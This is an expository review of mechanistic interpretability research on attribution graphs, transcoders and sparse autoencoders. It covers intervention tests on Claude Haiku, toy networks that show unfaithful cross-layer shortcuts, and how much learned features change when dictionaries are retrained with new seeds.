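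The standard example of a successful test uses the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas features through Texas features to "say Austin" features, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the "say a capital" features barely changed, as expected from the graph. When they then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

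In these experiments, the researchers change a feature's activation and calculate the resulting MLP outputs. They hold the outputs at those values over a chosen range of layers, and the original model computes the remaining layers. Ameisen and colleagues also hold the attention patterns at their original values, so their tests can't detect effects that work by changing where the model attends.

The changes often have to be large. Setting a feature to zero may not alter the answer, so the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its original value. On the acronym prompt NDAG, reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the output, but multiplying it by minus five had a clear effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism and have to overcompensate for the rest. A large enough change might also alter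 the answer even if the feature plays a small role on the unmodified prompt.

In more systematic tests on 20 prompts, they suppressed every feature in turn and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the size of this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. This supports using influence to decide what to prune.

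Ameisen and colleagues next tested pairs of features. For every feature on 20 prompts, they held the changed MLP outputs fixed over three layers, from the feature's own layer to two layers later. They then recorded the relative change in each downstream feature and compared it with the pair's influence in the graph. The average Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.72, so the graphs ranked the effects by size fairly well.

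The correlation is a weaker test of whether the graph gets the direction or exact size of an effect right. Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues also took absolute values of the measured changes. A feature that the graph showed as promoting another could therefore suppress it in the model without lowering the correlation. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the test includes direct effects.

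A third test compared the local replacement model as a whole with the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed the internal state of both models at one token, in one of three ways:

- by changing the activation of an earlier feature
- by adding the direction that a feature reads
- by adding a random direction

At each later layer, they subtracted the unperturbed state from the perturbed one to get the change in each model. They compared the two changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and by normalised squared error. One layer after the intervention, the similarity was about 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and the error was about 0.4. If the error is relative to the squared length of the original model's change, two changes of equal length at that angle would have an error of 0.4, so the changes at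 this layer may differ in direction but not in length.

The disagreement between the local replacement model and the original model grows over further layers. The direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, but its size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues think the fixed normalisation denominators may be responsible, since the original model rescales a growing vector and the local replacement model doesn't. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities.

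Larger dictionaries had better replacement and completeness scores, but they were slightly worse at predicting the direction of a change and clearly worse at predicting its size. A team that chose its transcoder by those scores alone could end up with one that predicts interventions less well. The results also suggest that short stretches of a graph deserve more confidence than long chains. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decay over longer chains seems at odds with their successful case studies. However, those tests were much easier to pass because they mostly involved strong changes to whole groups of features.

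### Why tracing fails

Some failures come from the frozen attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces the output back to the earlier "Sally", which is correct but explains very little, because the model used attention to find the word that followed "Aunt" last time and the graph doesn't show how. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases where this limitation made their graphs essentially useless.

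Reconstruction errors cause other failures. Haiku's refusal of the malware request with scrambled spelling is an extreme case, but the problem also affects open models. In an August 2025 review with researchers from five organisations, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are in many cases so common that the important circuits can't be traced.

A graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default for questions, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a reader needs to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but a standard graph shows only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This approach requires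 guessing which second prompt to use, whereas the graphs are attractive partly because they can reveal mechanisms nobody had thought to look for.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say during" feature active on all of them. In the smallest transcoder, which has 300,000 features, one feature was active on six of the prompts. In the largest transcoder, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. Two prompts that rely on the same mechanism can therefore produce graphs with different features, and a larger transcoder makes this more likely.

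### Adding attention to the graph

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. An attention head first calculates a score for every pair of positions, one that is looking for information (the query) and one that may supply it (the key). It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. In simplified form, the score is

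score(q, k) = *r*(q)ᵀ *W* *r*(k),

where *r*(q) and *r*(k) are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and *W* is a matrix belonging to the head. A sparse autoencoder can write each vector as a sum of features plus a bias and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

contribution of features i and j = *a*ᵢ *a*ⱼ *v*ᵢᵀ *W* *v*ⱼ.

Here *a* is a feature's activation and *v* is its direction. The largest terms indicate which combinations of features made the head attend where it did.

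A reader also needs to know which attention heads carried the information along each edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers spanned. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, so they could calculate each head's contribution separately.

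For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the attention calculation of selected heads, roughly 3–10% of the total. The model then predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". On a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), they suppressed "opposite" features in the same way, and the model's prediction shifted from "grand" (large) towards synonyms of "petit".

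The method also partly explained how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. Ameisen and colleagues had already found three "correct answer" features, and activating them on option C made the model answer C, but they did not know whether attention used these features. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to them, and interventions on the features supported this. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

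In another case, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out a banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Some heads appear to respond when the object and the colour fit together, and others when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer to "No".

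These gains have drawbacks. Edges that pass through an MLP were linear with transcoders but no longer are, so they may be uninterpretable or apply only very close to the prompt being studied. The pairwise terms also explain a single score, whereas the attention pattern depends on how the scores for all positions compare. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for the other positions, but they have to search by hand for the ones that prevented the head from attending there. Their evidence consists of worked examples, so it doesn't show how far the original share of a quarter would rise.

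### Replications on open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced circuit-tracer, a library that participants in the company's fellowship programme developed. It supported Google's Gemma-2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.2 1B. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI released a separate library, and the interpretability company Goodfire wrote its own for internal use. According to the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, these replications reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs were generally sensible but had some uninterpretable components and missing pieces. On a version of the Dallas prompt, for example, Gemma-2 2B also has Texas features followed by "say Austin" features, plus shortcuts.

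A graph that looks sensible can still be hard to judge, as Goodfire's work shows. Its researchers traced how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. They found features that promote suitable numbers for a narrow range of starting years, and one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. This result differs somewhat from an earlier account of the same behaviour that didn't use transcoders. The joint review suggests that sparse training probably makes the features so narrow. If so, part of the difference comes from the transcoders.

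The review also compares transcoder designs on GPT-2, using the average replacement score on 260 curated prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally scored higher than per-layer ones, though not dramatically, even with similar numbers of parameters. An alternative that needs less compute adds a direct linear connection from a per-layer transcoder's input to its output. This improved the reconstruction but not the replacement score, possibly because the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers.

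The researchers also trained one of these modified transcoders to make the whole replacement model's output closer to GPT-2's. They measured the difference between the two models' output probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

| Measure | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from GPT-2's output (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
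| Unexplained variance (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score (higher is better) | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The output became much more accurate, but a slightly smaller share of the influence ran through features. So a transcoder that does better on a next-token test like the one that produced the 50% figure won't necessarily give more complete graphs.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present a library that makes it easier to train cross-layer transcoders outside large companies. They trained one for Llama-3.2 1B, with 65,536 features in each of the model's 16 layers, in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors. For GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B, they report an explained variance of about 0.7–0.8, a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. They present the similarity of these values to those of earlier implementations as evidence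 that the library works correctly.

With a replacement score of 0.8, a fifth of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, so the completeness score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the graphs explain 95% of the computation. If both scores describe the same unpruned graphs, the average path has about four steps (0.2 divided by 0.05), though rounding makes this very approximate. Completeness is high partly because the error is spread over several steps.

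None of these values is a success rate, because nobody judged for each prompt whether the explanation succeeded. An average replacement score of 0.8 could mean that every graph scores 0.8, or that four in five score 1 and the rest score 0. Even a high score on a single graph doesn't show that the graph explains the output. Both scores take the frozen attention patterns as given, so the "Aunt Sally" graph could score well and still omit the reason for the answer. The scores also don't measure whether a person can interpret the features or whether the original model responds to interventions as predicted.

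Graph scores take little computation, which can tempt researchers to rely on them. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that labels and groups features automatically. Its author validated the program with graph scores and the stability of its results across prompts, but had not yet carried out the planned interventions. The author therefore claims only medium confidence for short factual prompts on Gemma-2 2B, and low confidence for larger models or long chains of reasoning.

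## Toy models whose true circuit is known

Nobody knows the true circuit of a commercial language model, so researchers can only check whether a graph predicts how the model behaves. For this reason, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) calls the usual measures of faithfulness proxies. When researchers set the weights of a tiny network by hand, they know its true circuit and can check whether the transcoder's features do the same thing as the network's neurons.

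### Memorising a repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, uses a single layer that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value. The layer needs two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The training data consisted of lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these lists learned almost exactly the neurons in the formula.

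Olah then repeated one list, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to this list and writes the whole answer at once. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on the list. The original layer does not treat this list specially, so the transcoder had memorised something that the model had not.

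The sparsity loss explains why. On the repeated list, the faithful solution needs three active features and the memorised one needs only one. At 5% repetition, memorising saves an average of 0.1 active features per input. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the repetition rate and the weight of the sparsity loss, so memorisation requires both repetition and a sparsity loss. Text from the web also contains passages that recur word for word, such as software licences. Language models probably memorise some of them, in which case a feature for the whole passage would be correct. Reconstruction error alone doesn't show whether such a feature reflects memorisation by the language model.

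### Matching derivatives as a repair

A small change to the input distinguishes the transcoder from the original layer. Suppose the memorising feature adds the first three numbers, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three outputs. On the repeated list this gives 1, 1, 1, which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the original layer lowers only the first output, but the transcoder lowers all three.

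A layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, records such differences. Olah therefore proposes an additional training loss, called Jacobian matching:

‖*J*(MLP) − *J*(transcoder)‖²

Computing both full matrices would take an enormous amount of computation. Olah instead multiplies each by the same random vector and penalises the squared difference between the results, which on average is equivalent to comparing the full matrices. In effect, this nudges the input in a random direction and checks that both outputs move the same way. In the absolute-value example, the extra loss removed the memorising feature, although some other features remained slightly rotated.

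A transcoder might artificially correct its derivatives, with little loss of sparsity, by learning barely active features with large weights. Olah reports that the tanh penalty helps prevent this. Matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other features, the Jacobian contains small traces of those other features, and a good transcoder should leave them out.

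The match is far from perfect in practice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared Jacobians for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B by cosine similarity. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. Features that closely copy a single neuron of the model reached the same score alone, while all the remaining features together reached only about 0.05. Because of Olah's point about superposition, this low score doesn't prove that the remaining features are wrong, but their derivatives give almost no support for them.

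### A two-step circuit that becomes one step

Olah expects a limit on how much a transcoder can differ from the model's own computation, because it has to predict each MLP's output from the model's true residual stream in a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same program. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained because its features can write to a later layer without reading the outputs of the layers in between.

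Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, show what can then go wrong. They built a network with two MLP layers and no attention that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false, and the first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
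- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and f is 1 if b is true and a is false. g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both XORs are true. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It used only eight first-layer features, which acted as a lookup table. Four of them correspond to the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and they write both the intermediate results and the final one. The other four detect cases in which one of the XORs is false. A graph made with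 this transcoder goes directly from the inputs to the answer, whereas the network computes the answer through e, f, g and h.

### Why the loss rewards the shortcut

Counting active features shows what the transcoder gains. Of the 16 inputs, four make both XORs false, eight make exactly one true and four make both true. If the transcoder has no constant terms, it needs at least one active feature for any input that makes an output nonzero.

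A transcoder that copies the network has one active first-layer feature on eight inputs and two on four inputs, an average of 1 active feature per input. The second-layer feature is active on four inputs and adds 0.25 to the average. The first layer can instead memorise the 12 inputs with nonzero outputs, using one feature for each, which lowers its average to 0.75. In a cross-layer transcoder, the four features for the true inputs can also write the final result, so the second layer needs no features.

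| Solution | First layer | Second layer | Average active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the network's neurons | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Memorise the first layer only | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Memorise both layers (cross-layer only) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

The trained transcoder had about two active features per input, more than any of these. Lange and colleagues standardised the activations, which turns an output of zero into a nonzero target, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

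The actual sparsity loss also depends on the length of each feature's concatenated decoder vector, but this does little to prevent the shortcut. A feature that writes two values of 1 to the first layer has a decoder length of √2 ≈ 1.41. Writing another 1 to the second layer raises the length to √3 ≈ 1.73. The extra output adds only 0.32, while a separate feature for it would add 1. In general, writing equally strongly to N layers gives a total decoder length of about √N with one feature and N with separate ones. The tanh in the loss reduces the penalty for the extra output further.

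Lange and colleagues suggest measuring the decoder length separately for each layer and adding the lengths, which would raise the 0.32 to 1. They consider this the most promising fix but had not tested it. A reader who tried it on transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen 3 reported little change in how active features were distributed across the layers. This may be because the tanh also flattens the summed lengths.

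### What per-layer transcoders avoid

A per-layer transcoder can't take the cross-layer shortcut, because only second-layer features can write to the second layer. When Lange and colleagues trained one on the same network, it recovered the real second step. Its second layer read only e, f, g and h and was active on exactly the four true inputs.

But per-layer transcoders can still memorise within a layer, as in Olah's example, and their training data does not guarantee the right answer. A second network could have the same first layer but a second layer that ignores e, f, g and h. This second layer would have four neurons, one for each true input, that read the original inputs, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). On all 16 inputs, every MLP would receive and produce the same numbers as in the first network, so the two networks would yield identical training data and, with the same seed, identical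 transcoders. Someone comparing the graphs would find no difference, even though the networks work differently. Jacobian matching could distinguish them, because slightly increasing e on a true input raises the final result only in the first network.

Per-layer transcoders generally give longer graphs with lower replacement scores than cross-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues propose a compromise in which features can write only to the next few layers, for example five. Training would also take much less compute in a deep model, but a feature could still skip steps within its five layers.

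### Which interventions reveal a missing step

Interventions in the original model can expose the shortcut, but the most common kind would miss it. When a and c are true and b and d are false, e, g and i are all 1. In the memorising transcoder, one feature writes all three values. If a researcher suppresses that feature in the first layer and lets the original network compute the second, e and g fall to 0, the second-layer neuron no longer reaches its threshold, and i also falls to 0. The incorrect graph predicts this same result, so it passes the test.

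A better test removes e after the first layer and changes nothing else. The graph predicts no change in i because none of its active features read e, but in the network i becomes ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Lange and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which cuts the connection between two layers. The test was easy to run in their network because every intermediate result had its own direction. In a language model, a researcher would first have to guess which step the graph had left out.

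Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that Anthropic's Dallas experiment was partly independent of the transcoder because the original model produced the answer "Sacramento". The features that the researchers manipulated still belonged to the transcoder, so such tests reduce the dependence on it without removing it.

Another reader of the LessWrong post by Lange and colleagues suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1, which should expose a lookup table. Lange and colleagues liked the idea, but replied that two different methods of multiplication would give the same output for every input and still be different circuits.

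### From toy networks to language models

Sixteen inputs are easy to memorise, and the much greater variety of real text may force a transcoder to learn intermediate steps. Lange and colleagues acknowledge this and looked for signs of the shortcut in two real models. On GPT-2 small, the first layer of their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while their jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. They also traced several dozen prompts on Gemma-2 2B with published transcoders. Nearly all the positive edge weight in the cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, but in the per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

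Both results fit the theory, but a cross-layer transcoder working as intended could also produce them. It is supposed to represent a feature that persists across layers only once, where the feature first appears, and this shifts activity towards early layers.

Newer measurements on a larger model show a weaker pattern. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base that always activates 360 features per token and learns how to divide them among 36 layers. The third layer received 13.8 features on average, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest when features were divided equally, and the last received 0.90. Zhuo and colleagues consider the early surplus consistent with the argument of Lange and colleagues. But layer 16 received the most features, 14.36, so most of the computation had not collapsed into the first layers.

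The most concrete case is the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features for words related to selling combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested pure memorisation. The intervention is good evidence that the verb features affect the model's output, but it doesn't settle how the model normally completes the licence. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer graph could be the correct one.

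Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two open cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a five-layer language model on children's stories, as a middle ground between toy and real models. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, which made the neurons easy to interpret. They then trained a per-layer transcoder of the same size and sparsity on one layer. Its reconstruction error was only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest transcoder feature was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder did worse, at 0.465. The transcoder could have copied the layer exactly, and it reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly, but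 it recovered many of the neurons only roughly. Korznikov and colleagues did not test cross-layer transcoders.

### Why repeated runs can agree on a wrong circuit

Retraining with a new seed changes where training starts but not the loss. In the count for the XOR network, only one solution reaches the minimum of 0.75, apart from the order and scaling of its features. Each of the 12 inputs with a nonzero output must have exactly one active feature, and no two of these inputs can share a feature. Every run that finds the minimum therefore produces the same lookup table, and every graph leaves out the same step. A researcher could retrain the transcoder ten times and get ten matching graphs that are all unfaithful.

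Agreement between seeds makes it unlikely that a graph is an accident of one training run, but it can't show whether the runs agree because of the model or because of the loss and training text, which they also share. Changing those shared conditions is more informative. For the licence prompt, a second cross-layer transcoder with another seed might well have confirmed the memorisation explanation, whereas switching to per-layer transcoders cast doubt on it. That check is still incomplete, because both kinds of transcoder use fewer active features by memorising repeated text.

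## The same model traced with retrained dictionaries

If a researcher retrains a transcoder with a new seed and traces the same prompt again, the language model hasn't changed, so any difference between the two graphs comes from the tracing tool. Most of the evidence on the size of these differences comes from sparse autoencoders, usually on small models. Shabalin and Piotrowski did retrain transcoders, but their main results cover only one layer of one model.

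### Matching features between two dictionaries

The features in a dictionary have no natural order, and shuffling them doesn't change what the dictionary computes. Feature 500 in one dictionary may be the same as feature 20,000 in another, so researchers have to pair the features up before they can count how many the dictionaries share.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They matched the features in three steps:

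1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every encoder vector in one dictionary and every encoder vector in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. (The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, does this efficiently.)
2. Repeat this with the decoder vectors.
3. Count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

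By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their features. The similarities fell into a high and a low cluster, and taking each feature's nearest neighbour gave essentially the same percentage. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.15. But 0.7 is still fairly lenient, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees between matched features.

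The shared portion was only 30% for an autoencoder with 131,072 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B. On Pythia-160M, the overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose increased either the number of features or the number active per token, and it rose with longer training. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features active on each token, had less overlap than autoencoders with a plain ReLU and a penalty on the sum of activations. In the conference version of the paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that the abrupt cutoff in TopK may make training more sensitive to its starting point. They did not test the JumpReLU dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues use for tracing.

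Very small dictionaries can be highly reproducible. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with 15 features to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. They retrained it with five seeds and matched an average of 14 of the 15 features (93.3%). However, 15 broad categories would be too few to explain how a model picks a particular word.

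Training more large dictionaries doesn't quickly produce a complete list of features. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these features are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description could tell active from inactive examples with 86.5% accuracy. The feature paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words. So a clear label on a graph node doesn't mean a retrained dictionary would contain the same feature.

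Training a separate dictionary for each of two models can make them look more different than they are. If two identical copies of Llama 3 8B were given dictionaries trained from different seeds, 70% of the features in each dictionary would appear to be unique to one copy. Published dictionaries can hide this problem when they share a seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose therefore think that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on the shared seed.

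### More data and larger dictionaries

Insufficient training explains some of the disagreement. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2 2B, 2% of the features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to the reference at 5 million tokens. Someone who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may therefore stop before the features have settled.

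Ghosh and colleagues also prove that training on a fixed fraction of the data eventually gives the same features as training on all of it, but only under strong conditions, one of which is that all the best solutions to the training objective contain the same features, apart from their order. If several different dictionaries are equally good, more data won't determine which one a run learns. A unique solution can still be unfaithful, as with the lookup table for the XOR network in the previous section, which was the only optimum.

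Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in their 4,096-feature autoencoders had matches in every larger autoencoder they trained, up to 131,072 features.

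The 70% from Peng and colleagues is a share of the smaller dictionary, so it conflicts less with the 30% for Llama than it seems to. Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. A core of common features can stay stable while the large majority change. Peng and colleagues also varied the dictionary's size and training text, so their results don't directly measure the effect of a new seed.

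### Transcoders retrained with a new seed

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had a feature with an encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7. They also identified "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron in the original MLP.

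| Dictionary size | Features shared between seeds | Shared features as % of dictionary | Neuron features as % of shared features | Shared features as % of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% | 13.7% |

Most shared features are neuron features in every dictionary except the largest, where they make up slightly less than half. At every size, around nine in ten neuron features reappeared, compared with only 9% of the other features in the smallest dictionary and about 1% in the largest. Increasing the dictionary from 32,000 to a million features added only 12,200 shared ones, for a total of 22,000. That is close to the 20,480 neurons in the original layer, counting each neuron's positive and negative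 values separately.

The last column is the most relevant to circuit tracing, because a graph contains only active features. Of the 64 features active on a typical token, about 19 would have a counterpart in the other transcoder at the smallest size and about 9 at the largest. These counterparts still might not appear in the other graph, since they might not be active on the same token.

Other transcoders may be more stable. In the late layers of the published Gemma Scope transcoders, neuron features account for more than half of activations, compared with at most 25% in these retrained ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski also mention that JumpReLU transcoders have a substantial number of recurring features that don't match a neuron. They found that neuron features make up about 40% or more of the graph nodes in the last third of a model's layers, but at most a third in early layers. If neuron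 features are equally reproducible elsewhere, the later part of a graph should change less than the earlier part when the transcoders are retrained.

The starting weights seem to be part of the explanation. In two TopK transcoders with 262,000 features each, the encoder vectors of features that matched a neuron had rotated nearly to right angles with their random starting directions. For the other features, the median similarity to the starting direction was 0.48. Many of these had barely moved, so a new seed gave different directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the features that were ever active had rotated a long way, whether or not they matched a neuron.

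When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training from the neurons' directions, 92% of encoder vectors ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% from a random start. Starting from the neurons would probably make separate runs agree more. But some of that agreement would come from the shared starting point, so it would be weak evidence that the runs had found the same structure independently.

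### Graphs made from neurons

Building graphs from the model's neurons avoids the problem of dictionary seeds, because the neurons are fixed parts of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features on 30 random prompts, using the same number of active units per token for both. With 10 to 100 active units, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. A graph that includes every neuron has a replacement score of 1 because it leaves out nothing from the MLPs, but it is far too large to read.

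The replacement score may understate how much of the relevant computation the neurons capture. Shabalin and Piotrowski also ran the model with only its strongest neurons, after training a linear map to correct each MLP's output. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's answers.

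Neurons are worse than transcoder features at representing very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases and checked the text on which each unit was most active. The chosen transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the chosen neuron almost never did. Graphs made from neurons are easier to reproduce but may be harder to explain.

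### Features that change within a stable subspace

The low similarity of unmatched features doesn't necessarily mean that the second dictionary has lost the information they carried. As an invented example, suppose one dictionary has three features that point along the axes of a three-dimensional space. Another seed gives three features with these directions:

- (2, 2, −1)/3
- (2, −1, 2)/3
- (−1, 2, 2)/3

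These directions are also at right angles to one another and span the same space. But no feature in one dictionary has a similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would produce no matches.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the seed dependence in sparse autoencoders is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. For every feature in one run, they calculated the fraction of other runs that contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This fraction averaged about 0.75 but was close to 0 or 1 for most features, so they called features found in at least 95% of runs stable and those found in at most 5% unstable.

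The unstable features' directions spanned a smaller part of the residual stream than those of stable features, and this part was similar across runs. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, was 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. In GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, 59–65% is about 450 to 500. Two subspaces that large would overlap considerably even by chance, so overlap alone is not strong evidence of a shared subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features by their directions. It worked almost as well on features from another seed as on features from the seed it was trained on, which chance overlap would not readily explain.

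The unstable features were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and next-token prediction. Automatic descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned spelling and punctuation, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

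As a possible remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and started a new autoencoder from the ones that had reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a normal autoencoder. Some features became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that the unstable directions also help with reconstruction.

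The results for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 4B are compatible. Shabalin and Piotrowski show that most individual features of their transcoders don't reappear after retraining, but they did not examine whether those features span a stable subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues did, but in autoencoders. A subspace shared across retrained transcoders would help analysts compare groups of features, but it would not make individual nodes comparable.

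Whether two features count as the same also depends on the similarity measure. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical decoder vectors but never be active together, or be active in exactly the same pattern but write in unrelated directions. Both are possible even when the autoencoders reconstruct their input perfectly.

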